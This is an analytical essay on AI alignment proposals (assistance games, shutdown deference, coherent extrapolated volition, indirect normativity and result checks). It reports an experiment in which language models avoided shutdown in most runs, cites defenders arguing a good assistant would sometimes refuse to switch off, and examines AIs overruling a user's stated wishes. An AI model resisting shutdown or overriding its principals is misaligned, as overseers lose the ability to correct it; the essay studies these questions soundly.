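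*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem with the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a horrified programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips. If it now has to guess between the other two options, it has an even chance of being right, so it may do better to shut down and let people pursue what they really want. But it could also stay on, learn which option fits people's behavior best, and act on that one. If people want none of the three, the AI will still fill the world with red paperclips or yellow staples, even after studying people carefully.

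In the example of Ana's trip, letting her decide is worth 8.45 to the AI that serves her actual preferences. If the AI could learn for certain from her messages whether she wants the trip, it would book the trip only when she does, which is worth 9 minus any value lost by reading them. It would therefore prefer reading her messages to letting her decide whenever that loss was below 0.55. Letting her decide would be just as good only if she never made a mistake.

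The choice between actual and extrapolated preferences still matters after the AI has learned everything. If an AI that serves actual preferences has learned them correctly, it knows what Ana would object to and mostly avoids it, so she loses little when it stops asking her. An extrapolating AI also knows what she would object to, but does it anyway whenever her extrapolated self would approve.

### Replies from defenders of assistance games

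*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped develop assistance games, answered the criticism. Russell argued that the paperclip story describes an AI that is absolutely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every theory except the three about paperclips and staples. An AI that started with a wide range of theories would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

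Russell also denied that the AI could simply stay on and watch, because watching is an action too and people might object to it, for instance if the machine were blocking a railway line. Unless the AI was sure that watching was harmless, it would have reason to announce this plan as well and let people stop it. If its final theory was slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

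Yudkowsky replied that the AI could stop asking while still uncertain, as long as it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth the trouble of getting it. He also thought that any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle on a goal far from human values, and that if the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it. According to the 2022 article, the disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that people cannot correct.

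Other defenders accept that a good assistant would sometimes refuse to switch off. They compare it to caring parents, who don't grant a toddler's angry wish that they were dead. These defenders also argue that a patient AI would not stop learning early. An AI with a billion years to use what it learned should be willing to spend a thousand of them, a millionth of the total, on a question whose answer had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result. On this view, if the AI's theories include the true one and it has considered the evidence properly, its belief that shutting down would be bad for people is probably correct.

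This last reply depends on the condition "if its theories include the truth", but people want an off switch mainly for the case where the designers got something wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described scenarios in which programmers' errors in representing the possible goals remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. He recommended looking for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the program works.

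Russell's condition is also harder to meet for extrapolated preferences. A theory about them includes a choice of extrapolation procedure, and if the designers chose badly, Ana's behaviour may never show it.

### Stopping because someone said so

All of these models treat an objection as evidence, and stronger evidence can always outweigh it. A designer could instead have the AI stop when Ana objects, whatever it concludes about her reasons.

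Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an example of this kind of deference. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but Thorstad suggests separating that preference from what the dog prefers given that someone has told him to drop it. He doubts some of the arguments that powerful AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because those arguments assume a lot about what else the AIs would want. An AI with several goals, including respect for what people want, might accept shutdown even if staying on would serve one of those goals.

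Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models from 2025 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a separate test by another team, three leading models all complied once they were told exactly how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that people should clearly state such requests and the reasons for them. The experiments involved a simple task with little at stake, so they can't show how a system would behave if it thought the person was wrong about her deepest wishes.

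A rule of always stopping has a price, as Thorstad stresses when he writes of a "safety tax" on performance. In the example, honouring every objection is worth 3.5 by Ana's extrapolated preferences, and ignoring them all is worth 8. But those figures assume that the AI is right about 90 per cent of its plans. If it is really right about a proportion p of them, the values are

ignoring every objection: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

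honouring every objection: 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1.

These are equal at p = 0.6. Below that, the AI should stop whenever Ana objects, even if she objects to most of what she would later approve of. An AI that is right five times out of ten but believes it is right nine times out of ten will not see the need for this rule. People can't easily measure how often an AI is right about extrapolated preferences, which is a reason to build the rule in from the start instead of leaving the AI to work out when to follow it.

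### Berlin's warning and Fred's genie

The calculation covers what would be best for Ana but not whether anyone has the right to overrule her. People have long disagreed about that question.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how a respectable idea about freedom can become a justification for force. People want to be their own masters but notice that impulses sometimes rule them, so they divide themselves into a rational, far-sighted higher self and an impulsive lower one, and call the higher one real. Someone else then claims to know what a person's real self wants. Once others accept this claim, he can force her to do something and say she is free because she is doing what she truly wants.

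Berlin accepted that people may sometimes be right to coerce others for a good purpose, such as public health, but he objected to pretending that this wasn't coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. An AI that booked the trip over Ana's protests and reported that it had done what she wanted would be doing the same.

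Berlin had political movements in mind, some of which identified the real self with a nation or a class. Extrapolation starts from one person's own desires, which makes it harder to pass off somebody else's aims as what her real self wants. The designer could still do so, though, by choosing which facts, motives and arguments go into the extrapolation. Berlin's argument doesn't show that overruling Ana is always wrong, but it does show that an AI should describe this as overruling her and not treat "she would want it" as a substitute for her consent.

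Yudkowsky shared much of this worry in the essay that proposed coherent extrapolated volition. He wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky made an exception for parents and children, but considered it dangerous.

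Yudkowsky did not think the same rule was safe for a far more powerful helper. He imagined a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred angrily orders the genie to stop arguing. He saw little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

The genie example shows that obeying a request can be deadly when the helper is powerful enough. It doesn't show that the helper should act against Fred's wishes, since a genie could save him by refusing his wish without imposing another one. The two reasons for the human rule may be weaker for an AI, which might extrapolate better and have no urge to meddle. But Fred would have trouble confirming either, and a genie's mistake could harm him much more than a friend's.

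Yudkowsky built some caution into his proposal. He made it easier for the extrapolation to prevent something than to bring it about, and he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down safely, instead of guessing, if the extrapolation became too chaotic. However, the warnings that can prevent something come from people's extrapolated selves, who foresee that their present selves would regret it. These warnings don't protect Ana when she objects to something her extrapolated self approves of.

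### When overriding seems right

A friend who doesn't know their orange juice is poisoned may shout when someone takes it away, but that is almost no evidence about whether they want to be poisoned. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car shouldn't obey a child who accidentally switches it to manual, but it should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow.

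The friend with the juice needs only a short interruption and a one-sentence explanation. They will almost certainly agree once they hear it, and if they don't, the helper has learned something important. The objections to watch for are therefore those that persist after an explanation, which is where Yudkowsky set the limit for human helpers.

In the first example, the extrapolating AI was 86 per cent confident after Ana's first objection that she would approve on reflection. Suppose it then explains its reasons, and afterwards only 5 per cent of the people who would approve on reflection still object, compared with 90 per cent of those who would not. If Ana objects again, the AI's confidence falls to 25 per cent and it cancels the trip. This works when the distance, as Yudkowsky measures it, is short. If people would need years of education to appreciate the AI's reasons, the explanation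 changes few minds, and the AI learns little from a second objection. It then goes ahead with the trip despite an objection Ana has thought about.

People sometimes refuse to listen without having thought it through. Yudkowsky described a version of Fred who asks for box A and won't discuss whether the diamond might be in box B, or what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called Fred's volition here muddled. Explanation has failed, but Fred has not really heard the argument. The helper can give him box A and let him be indignant when only a diamond is at stake, but if Fred asked for a glass that held poison, most people would still take it away.

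An AI that thinks it knows better can also offer a bet. Ana takes the trip, and if she doesn't think afterwards that it was better than saving, the AI refunds the cost and pays her some compensation. She can refuse, so the decision stays hers, and the AI pays if it is wrong. But Ana judges the bet after the trip has changed her, so the bet is fair only if the trip doesn't also change her standards in ways she would have rejected beforehand. The bet also doesn't work for a toddler or anyone else who can't understand the offer.

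### Knowing when to ask

An AI that leaves decisions to people still has to decide when to consult them. A robot usually has no reason to ask "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?", but it is vital to ask if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The AI also has to choose how to word its questions, because on some matters people's answers depend on the wording. It might then have to ask people how they want the question put.

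Supporters of extrapolation argue that an AI can't defer well to people without knowing their extrapolated preferences, because it needs those preferences to tell which questions matter and which wording brings out what someone really thinks. They therefore see deference as depending on extrapolation, not as an alternative to it.

A natural reply is that people can help each other without extrapolating preferences. Alice can help Bob, check with him about important things and avoid manipulating him, though she has no idea what he would want after a thousand years of reflection. She could probably do the same for an alien, and her mistakes would rarely be catastrophic unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that saying a certain word was the worst thing that could happen. Supporters of extrapolation answer that Alice understands Bob because they are both human, and that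 with an alien she would only be projecting human assumptions onto its behaviour. Critics of extrapolation respond that she should therefore begin by learning how the alien thinks, and be very careful until she has.

Both sides are partly right. The robot has to know a lot about people to ask about the cat, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means it can't learn all of this from behaviour alone. But the preference it has to know about is one the owner already has, her love for the cat. Only choosing between wordings of a question clearly requires a view about which answer is more truly hers, and there the AI can show her both wordings and let her see that her answers conflict. If the robot fails to ask a question, the owner can still shout when it starts to move, but this safeguard works only if the robot stops.

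### Intent and values on reflection

Some people dispute an earlier step, the idea that what a person intends is whatever accords with their values on reflection. When Ana tells the AI to leave her savings alone, she wants to keep the money in her account. She may not be claiming anything about what she would conclude after years of thought. A clever enough argument might persuade her to give the money away because somebody else would make better use of it. But she hasn't heard that argument or agreed to it, so giving the money away isn't part of what she intends today.

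This distinction gives an AI a target that requires little or no extrapolation, but the AI still has to interpret what Ana wants. To make long-term plans for her, it has to adopt some reading of her words and behaviour, and if its designers refuse to choose one, they will build one in without examining it. They can prefer readings that Ana would recognise as hers when the AI describes them to her.

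A person may also have preferences about how the AI should treat his later preferences. A man who is trying to quit smoking might tell the AI in the morning to refuse him a cigarette that night, however much he argues. If he then asks for one and objects when the AI refuses, he has expressed both preferences, so an AI that serves actual preferences still has to decide which to follow.

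## Committing to the procedure before its result is known

The man who told his AI in the morning to refuse him a cigarette that night knew what he was agreeing to, because he could picture the evening and how much he would want to smoke. Someone who agrees that an AI should act on the result of an extrapolation procedure doesn't know what the result will be, because nobody has worked it out. Supporters of this kind of prior commitment see that ignorance as an advantage.

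### Agreeing on a method

Arbital explains the advantage with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and both would consider a compromise figure wrong by a factor of a thousand. But they could agree to give the AI good rules for learning from evidence and let it work out the mass. Arbital adds that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

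Alice and Bob might do the same with their values. Alice expects her extrapolated preferences to differ from Bob's and would like the AI to follow hers. To win support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she would have to convince them that her extrapolated preferences are closer to theirs than Bob's are. She has no good way to do this while nobody knows what the procedure will produce, so all five have reason to agree to extrapolate everyone's preferences. They can also set up checks now, so that if Dennis and Evelyn build the AI years later, they can't quietly swap in a goal that suits them better.

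The comparison with the electron is imperfect. An experiment could convince Nannikan that he was wrong, because the electron has the same mass however he measures it. But if the choice of procedure partly determines a person's extrapolated preferences, Alice can always blame the procedure for a result she dislikes.

Alice and Bob may also agree to the procedure for incompatible reasons. Suppose they disagree about whether people should ever redesign their own minds, and each is 80 per cent sure that the procedure will produce the answer they favour. Both gladly sign, but the procedure can't produce both answers, so at least one of them will get a result they didn't expect. By signing, they have postponed their argument until neither can withdraw.

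People can also disagree about the method. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines several people who disagree about whose wishes should count. One wants to give equal weight to everyone alive, and another wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich person wants weight to follow present influence, an old-fashioned person wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children wants to count future generations. The commenter also points out that equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs. Powerful governments would likewise compare any agreement with what they could get by acting alone.

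Arbital's answer is to fix as little as possible in advance. The procedure would start from people now alive, partly because they are the ones who can protest or withdraw their support. If these people would, on reflection, want to include animals or the dead, their extrapolated preferences can add them later. A designer who included all mammals from the start might make a mistake that could not be undone. But Arbital concedes that the same reasoning could lead designers to extrapolate only themselves, since their own extrapolated preferences could add everybody else. It favors starting with everyone alive because this is fairer and less likely to start a fight. These reasons are sensible, but the designers have to accept them before the procedure has produced any result.

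### The Greeks who look at the result

Prior commitment can also stop the people in charge from rejecting a result merely because it offends them. Arbital returns to the ancient Greeks and their glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they suspect that they are wrong about some things. They can't tell the AI to do what is right, because they have to specify something it can compute. They could ask it to adopt whatever values people will hold in a thousand years, but the AI would influence those values. Without the AI, people might by then have ruined their minds while trying to improve them. The Greeks therefore have to say which changes in values count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts or hearing more arguments.

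Suppose the ancient Greeks write a procedure to extrapolate their preferences and look at the result before acting on it. They are horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle. If they now overrule the procedure, they lose the benefit of having written it. Arbital calls the temptation to overrule it a moral hazard, which the Greeks could avoid by agreeing beforehand not to look.

In Arbital's second version of the story, the Greeks virtuously refuse to look at their procedure's result in advance. The procedure has a flaw that appears only when a superintelligence runs it, and the AI turns their world into paperclips.

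Horror would not tell the Greeks which story they were in, because they would feel it either way. Suppose the procedure has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. A sound result is worth 1, a flawed one is worth −x, and rejecting a result leaves things as they are, at 0. Greeks who look are easily offended, so they reject 80 per cent of sound results, along with 95 per cent of flawed ones. The two policies are worth

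not looking: 0.9 − 0.1x

looking: 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.05x = 0.18 − 0.005x.

Looking is better if x is above about 7.6, or above about 83 if the procedure has a 99 per cent chance of being sound. So even very prejudiced Greeks should look if the worst flaw would be bad enough, as a world of paperclips probably would be.

The first story is also persuasive largely because of hindsight. Modern readers already think that the Greeks were wrong about battle, so they can see that the procedure worked. Designers who were horrified by their own procedure's result could not use hindsight to judge whether it had worked.

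### A goal that nobody has read

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes a general approach, named by Bostrom, in which designers specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The phrase "the number of grains of sand on this beach" is indirect in the same way, because it specifies one number although nobody knows which.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to make the idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He set out to specify a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He thought his was the first precise goal to meet this standard, though he did not consider it an adequate solution.

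*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction, in which the designer first writes down a mathematical model of one human brain. The designer then describes an imaginary environment where that brain can reflect for centuries with enormous computing power. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function the person finally produces. The description already determines that function, so the AI can act on its best estimate of it without anyone carrying out the reflection.

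Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, gives a short version. The utility of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then chooses the action that leads to the highest expected utility. Christiano suggests that the person could instead judge the actions themselves:

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be after that reflection.

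He thinks actions may be easier to evaluate than worlds because they are more familiar. Worlds are so large and complicated that someone might have to become a very different person to evaluate them. The person reflecting on an action would still have to understand its consequences, but only as well as the AI does.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to dam a river. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the reflecting person would value the dam at 10 and a 30 per cent chance that they would value it at −40. The expected value is 7 − 12 = −5, so the AI does not build it. If the AI later became certain that the reflecting person would approve, it would build the dam, even though no living person had done the reflecting or seen the conclusion. Its goal would still be the one the designer wrote down, and only its estimate of what that goal requires would have improved.

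Christiano had practical reasons for this design. People who fear a catastrophe may not have time to solve moral philosophy first, so he wanted to leave that work to someone with more time, even if that person was imaginary. He said that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he had defined, but that a precise definition would at least let critics make precise objections.

One critic of Christiano's proposal worried that the imaginary person might try to predict the AI while reflecting, which could let the AI steer them towards a utility function that was easy to maximise. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano assumes consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their outcomes. It suggests that this may bend ethics to fit the technology, even though its author favours consequentialism too. The designer has fixed the form of the answer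 in advance, so the person would have to hand over a utility function even if centuries of reflection persuaded them that ethics isn't about maximising anything.

### What people have agreed to

A separating couple might ask an arbitrator to divide their furniture and promise to accept the decision without knowing who will get the piano. They know how arbitrators usually decide, and that the decision will cover only their furniture. People who commit themselves to an extrapolation procedure for a superintelligence have no earlier cases to go by, and the result could affect every part of their lives.

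People who commit to the procedure before its result is known have consented to a description of it. "If we knew more" sounds harmless because they think of examples such as Fred and the diamond. But the result may depend on details that the description leaves out, or on consequences of the details that no reader has noticed. Their consent is good evidence that they like the idea of acting on what they would want if they knew more, but much weaker evidence that they would accept what the AI does.

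An AI could use a person's earlier agreement to the procedure to dismiss their later objections. Suppose Ana agreed to the procedure last year and now objects when the AI moves her savings. The designer can't settle her objection by replying that she authorised this. Her agreement was conditional on the procedure finding what she wanted on reflection, and she now doubts that it has.

Many people would have no part in committing to the procedure. Arbital's proposal would extrapolate the preferences of young children and of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, because ignoring them would be unfair. Including them would give them a share of influence over the result, but others would have made the commitment on their behalf.

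### The parliament and the 1 per cent

The published account of CEV provides a real example of the gap between a description and its result. For several years, it suggested settling disagreements with a procedure that would have given enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

The procedure was an imaginary parliament, which Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory to follow. Each theory sends delegates, who bargain over what the person should do. In 2016 Arbital's page on CEV applied the idea to humanity, with delegates representing people's extrapolated preferences.

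The delegates bargain as though the parliament will pick one vote at random and carry it out, so that each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if they can't reach a deal. The parliament never holds this lottery. The rule is meant to make majorities compromise, because 51 per cent of the delegates could otherwise ignore the other 49 per cent.

Arbital presented the power of determined minorities as a strength. Vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because they care intensely about doing so and most other people would gain little from hurting animals. The vegans could compromise on other matters to secure this one.

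Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be dangerous for an AI even if it pursued them exactly as intended, noticed that cruelty gives people bargaining power too. Yudkowsky described the problem in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99 per cent, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and this hell is worth −100. If the two sides can't agree, the lottery gives the 99 per cent an expected value of

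0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Because the hell would be worse than nothing, the majority would accept a deal in which the minority controls every resource in the universe, so long as nobody creates it. Yudkowsky wrote that the minority could "steal the entire future".

The minority's power comes from how much harm it wants to do. If heaven is worth 1 to the others and the minority's favourite outcome is worth −h, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01h to them.

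| How bad the minority's favourite outcome is for others (h) | What the lottery is worth to the others | The most they would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worth nothing to them) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.01 |

The minority is 1% of the population in every row. If it doesn't care what happens to others, it can extract at most 1% of the value of heaven. If it wants to hurt them badly enough, it can extract all of that value. A smaller group needs a worse hell to do this, so one person in a thousand would need an outcome more than 999 times as bad as heaven is good. But five people sharing a cake would have the same problem if one of them would do something to the others more than four times as bad as cake is good.

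These figures show the worst deal the 99 per cent would accept, and the 99 per cent might well get a better one. But if the two sides agreed on a deal halfway between heaven and the lottery, the 99 per cent would keep only 0.495 in the last row, so they would still lose half the value of the future because of 1 per cent of the population.

Cederborg's own example is darker because the minority doesn't settle for resources. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic and want an AI to inflict the worst punishment it can devise on them. Their demand is sincere, so they will give it up only for something else they value. They propose a milder punishment that the heretics would be certain to receive.

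Suppose the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population and the worst punishment is worth −2,000 to a heretic. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 20 = −19.01, so the heretics' delegates will prefer any certain punishment worth −19. The fanatics will also prefer the certain punishment to the lottery if they value it more than a hundredth as much as the worst one. Delegates who represent the heretics faithfully will therefore vote to punish them. Cederborg assumes that the AI has extrapolated everyone perfectly, so a better model of each person would not help.

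The effect can occur without religious fanatics or an outcome as bad as hell. Cederborg imagines two campaigners for animal rights, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants animals to stop suffering. Jeff says he wants the same, but he mostly wants other people to have the right morals, and when he learns that many well-informed people would still eat meat, he wants them punished. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary politics. In the parliament, Jeff would have far more influence than Todd, so even a vegan who liked Arbital's example might not like the result.

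About seven years passed between the page that proposed the parliament for CEV and Yudkowsky's note. One likely reason is that readers had seen the parliament work for moral theories and so trusted it to work for people. The rule is fairly safe for theories, because a person torn between two of them is unlikely to believe in one that demands the greatest possible harm to the other. But among billions of people, some will want to hurt others.

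Yudkowsky agreed that the flaw was more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator rule. He said that anyone who could not reliably notice such a problem "and scream about it", potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that ordinary humans probably shouldn't have tried to implement it anyway, even with a long time to deliberate, but he didn't say that the ideal itself was wrong.

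The description of the parliament was public, and someone eventually read it closely enough to find the flaw before anyone had built the parliament. Publishing a procedure long before it is used gives critics a chance to do this. But a person who committed to that version of CEV in 2020 would have been agreeing to the random-dictator rule and everything that followed from it, and would probably have thought it sounded fair.

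### Cederborg's condition

The obvious repairs have problems of their own. If the designer removes the lottery, the cruel 1 per cent lose their power, but any united majority can again do whatever it likes, so a 51 per cent majority with only a slight preference for hurting the other 49 per cent would get its way. If the designer instead allows only actions that leave nobody worse off by their own standards, the AI has no permitted option, because in a population of billions somebody will always object to whatever it does, including nothing.

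Cederborg proposes that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Under one version of the rule, the AI would count a preference about someone only if that preference showed concern for her well-being or if she would approve of counting it. The AI would ignore Fred's hatred of Steve, for example, unless Steve approved of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer vote for a hell. If the best outcome still open to them was worth nothing to everyone else, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to the others, and they would give up at most 0.01 in a deal.

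Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can guarantee each person influence over preferences about themselves. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so, but everyone else wants the AI to change him. Nobody cares about autonomy, everyone agrees that the group's will is to change Dave, and there are no side effects. An AI that serves the group would change him, whereas giving him influence over preferences about himself would mean leaving him alone. Cederborg concludes that every version of CEV fails this condition, since CEV serves what humanity wants on reflection.

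A defender of CEV could answer that the example leaves out what would protect Dave in practice. Most people do care about leaving others alone, and Yudkowsky meant CEV to be cautious about steering them. It might therefore leave knuckles to individuals, as Arbital says it should leave pizza toppings. Even so, Dave would be depending on the goodwill of billions of extrapolated strangers, and he would be committing to the procedure without knowing whether they have it.

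The condition also has gaps. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment is good for a heretic's soul, which looks like concern for her well-being. Many ordinary preferences are also about other people, such as the wish to lock up a violent criminal, who might not approve. And if the AI takes "would" to mean "would on reflection," Steve's extrapolated self could consent to something that the actual Steve is shouting at it to stop. Cederborg describes the condition as necessary but far from sufficient, and he is more confident about using it to reject proposals than to design one.

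### Replies to Cederborg

Anyone who commits to extrapolation in advance has to assume, without having seen a single fanatic extrapolated, that it would change what fanatics want. Several people who replied to Cederborg's posts thought it probably would. One argued that anyone who calls for eternal torture is confused and would stop if they reflected properly. This may be true of most such people, but Gabriel's point about Hume suggests that a well-informed person could still want something harmful. Cederborg adds that, whatever group the designers start with, the parliament rewards whoever is left with the strongest wish to hurt others. Even a mildly vindictive person could demand extra resources for giving up a punishment.

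The same critic asked why designers shouldn't simply exclude fanatics. The designers would have to decide who counts as a fanatic, which could restart the conflict that a shared procedure was supposed to avoid. The critic thought fanatics were unpopular enough for this exception to be safe. But the designers would still be judging some results unacceptable in advance, and so relying partly on their own values.

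Other replies concerned the arithmetic. One suggested that the problem would be milder if there were limits to how good or bad an outcome could be, but limits alone don't help. If hell is worth −1 and heaven only 0.01, the ratio is still 100 and the lottery is still worth less than nothing. Another reply was that future minds might be able to feel happiness as intense as the worst suffering. If heaven were as good as hell is bad, the lottery would be worth 0.98 and the minority could extract very little. This could make the parliament workable, but it relies on a guess about future minds, and the delegates represent people who are alive now.

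One commenter proposed two safeguards: people could have the AI erase all knowledge of them from other people's minds, and nobody would have to remain in a world they hadn't agreed to. Cederborg accepted that these would prevent some bad outcomes. But the fanatics want all heretics punished as a matter of principle, so forgetting particular heretics would not change what they want.

The most practical objection was that the first very capable AIs will probably follow instructions rather than pursue anyone's extrapolated preferences, so researchers should study instruction-following first. Cederborg replied that Arbital's plan begins with a limited AI that carries out tasks and moves on to CEV later. The people who control the first AI might also have less time than they expect. A government facing an election, or a coalition about to break up, might launch whatever procedure looked best at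 the time because it expected its successors to choose a worse one. The critic agreed that such procedures were worth analysing and disagreed mainly about priorities.

### When an earlier self decides

People sometimes commit in advance on serious matters, such as when they write an advance directive about their medical treatment. Doctors may then face a patient whose present behaviour conflicts with the directive.

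In 2016, a doctor in the Netherlands euthanized a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had earlier made a written request for euthanasia, to take place when she thought the time was right, but she could no longer discuss the request coherently. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she moved to get up during the procedure, relatives held her while the doctor completed it. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may carry out an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia.

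The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had defended the authority of such requests in the 1990s. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their interest in living a life they regard as good. Dementia may leave the first interest intact while destroying the ability to think about the second. Dworkin concluded that a decision the person made while competent should govern, even if she now seems content, because it expresses her view of how her whole life should go.

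Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagreed. People who write directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they can't revise the document after living through it. Dresser argued that doctors should give great weight to the patient in front of them, who can still enjoy things and suffer. A document written by a person with different concerns is a poor reason to let a contented patient die.

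In these cases an earlier self binds a later one through a choice it made and wrote down. When an AI acts on Ana's extrapolated preferences, a self that has never existed binds her. Dworkin's argument gives the extrapolated self little support, since it has never lived Ana's life or decided anything about it. Dresser's complaint that the earlier self knew too little applies less well, because the extrapolated self is by definition better informed. Her concern for the patient in front of the doctor applies more strongly, since Ana, unlike the Dutch patient, can explain her objection and answer questions about it.

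If Ana agrees to the procedure beforehand, her earlier self has made a real choice. But the document she signs only tells the AI to do what she would want. It doesn't mention her savings, her hours or a trip, so somebody else has to fill in those details. A doctor who received a directive like that would have no instruction to carry out.

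## Checking the result and keeping it reversible

Ana signed a document that left the details to somebody else, but she might still be safe if someone checked the result before the AI acted on it, or if she could cancel it afterwards. The weakest safeguard lets one person stop the AI before it starts, and the strongest lets people reverse its actions for as long as it runs.

### What a check is worth

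Suppose an extrapolation procedure gives a good result, worth 100, in 90 per cent of cases and a bad one, worth −1,000, in the other 10 per cent. If the designers act on the result irrevocably and without looking, they can expect

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.

A procedure that is right nine times out of ten is therefore not worth using this way. Now suppose reviewers look first. They catch 80 per cent of bad results and wrongly reject 10 per cent of good ones, and a rejection leaves things as they are, at 0. The expected value rises to

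0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 81 − 20 = 61.

If nobody reviews the result but people can undo a bad one after losing 50, the expected value is 90 − 0.1 × 50 = 85.

Checking can also do harm. Suppose the loss from a bad result is only 100, and prejudiced reviewers reject half of the good results and 80 per cent of the bad ones.

| Policy | Bad result costs 1,000, fair reviewers | Bad result costs 100, prejudiced reviewers |
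|---|---|---|
| Commit without looking | −10 | 80 |
| Check first | 61 | 43 |
| Undo bad results after losing 50 | 85 | 85 |

In the right-hand column, commitment does better than checking. As with the Greeks, checking does better once a bad result does enough harm, here above about 560. The last row assumes that people undo only bad results. If prejudice led them to undo half of the good ones too, without further loss, its right-hand figure would fall to 40.

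Rejecting a result may also be dangerous, for example if people need the AI's help to survive. In the first case, the reviewers reject 17 per cent of all results. If each rejection had a value of about −420 instead of 0, checking the results would be no better than committing to them without checking.

### The last judge

In the paper that proposed CEV, Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers look at the extrapolated outcome before they set the AI irrevocably in motion. He then asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been horrified by much of it. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thought any good future was guaranteed to have some feature that would horrify people now.

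His compromise was a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the outcome and answer only 1 (proceed) or 0 (stop). The judge could not ask for changes. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. Programmers who adjusted a running procedure until they liked the result would be taking over the world, but stopping it would leave humanity no worse off than before.

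Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no and can't use the judge's reasons to steer the next attempt. Examining the simulated future is also risky, because it might contain something that takes control of the examiner's mind.

A last judge should catch a world full of paperclips, and probably any failure that decent people of most periods would recognise. Yudkowsky described a harder case, in which a procedure that extrapolated each person separately might stop babies from becoming human adults, because a six-month-old has no preference for that future. The judge would see weeping parents, read sophisticated moral arguments for the change, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of them wrong.

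After a rejection, the designers will want to try again. Yudkowsky would have allowed them about three tries. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

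A result that passes after earlier attempts were rejected is more likely to be bad than one that passes first time. Suppose half of all design teams use a method that gives good results 90 per cent of the time, half use one that does so only 10 per cent of the time, and the judge is as accurate as the fair reviewers. If the judge passes a team's first attempt, there is an 18 per cent chance that the result is bad. If the judge rejects two attempts and passes the third, the chance is 57 per cent, because the rejections make it more likely that the team is using the poor method.

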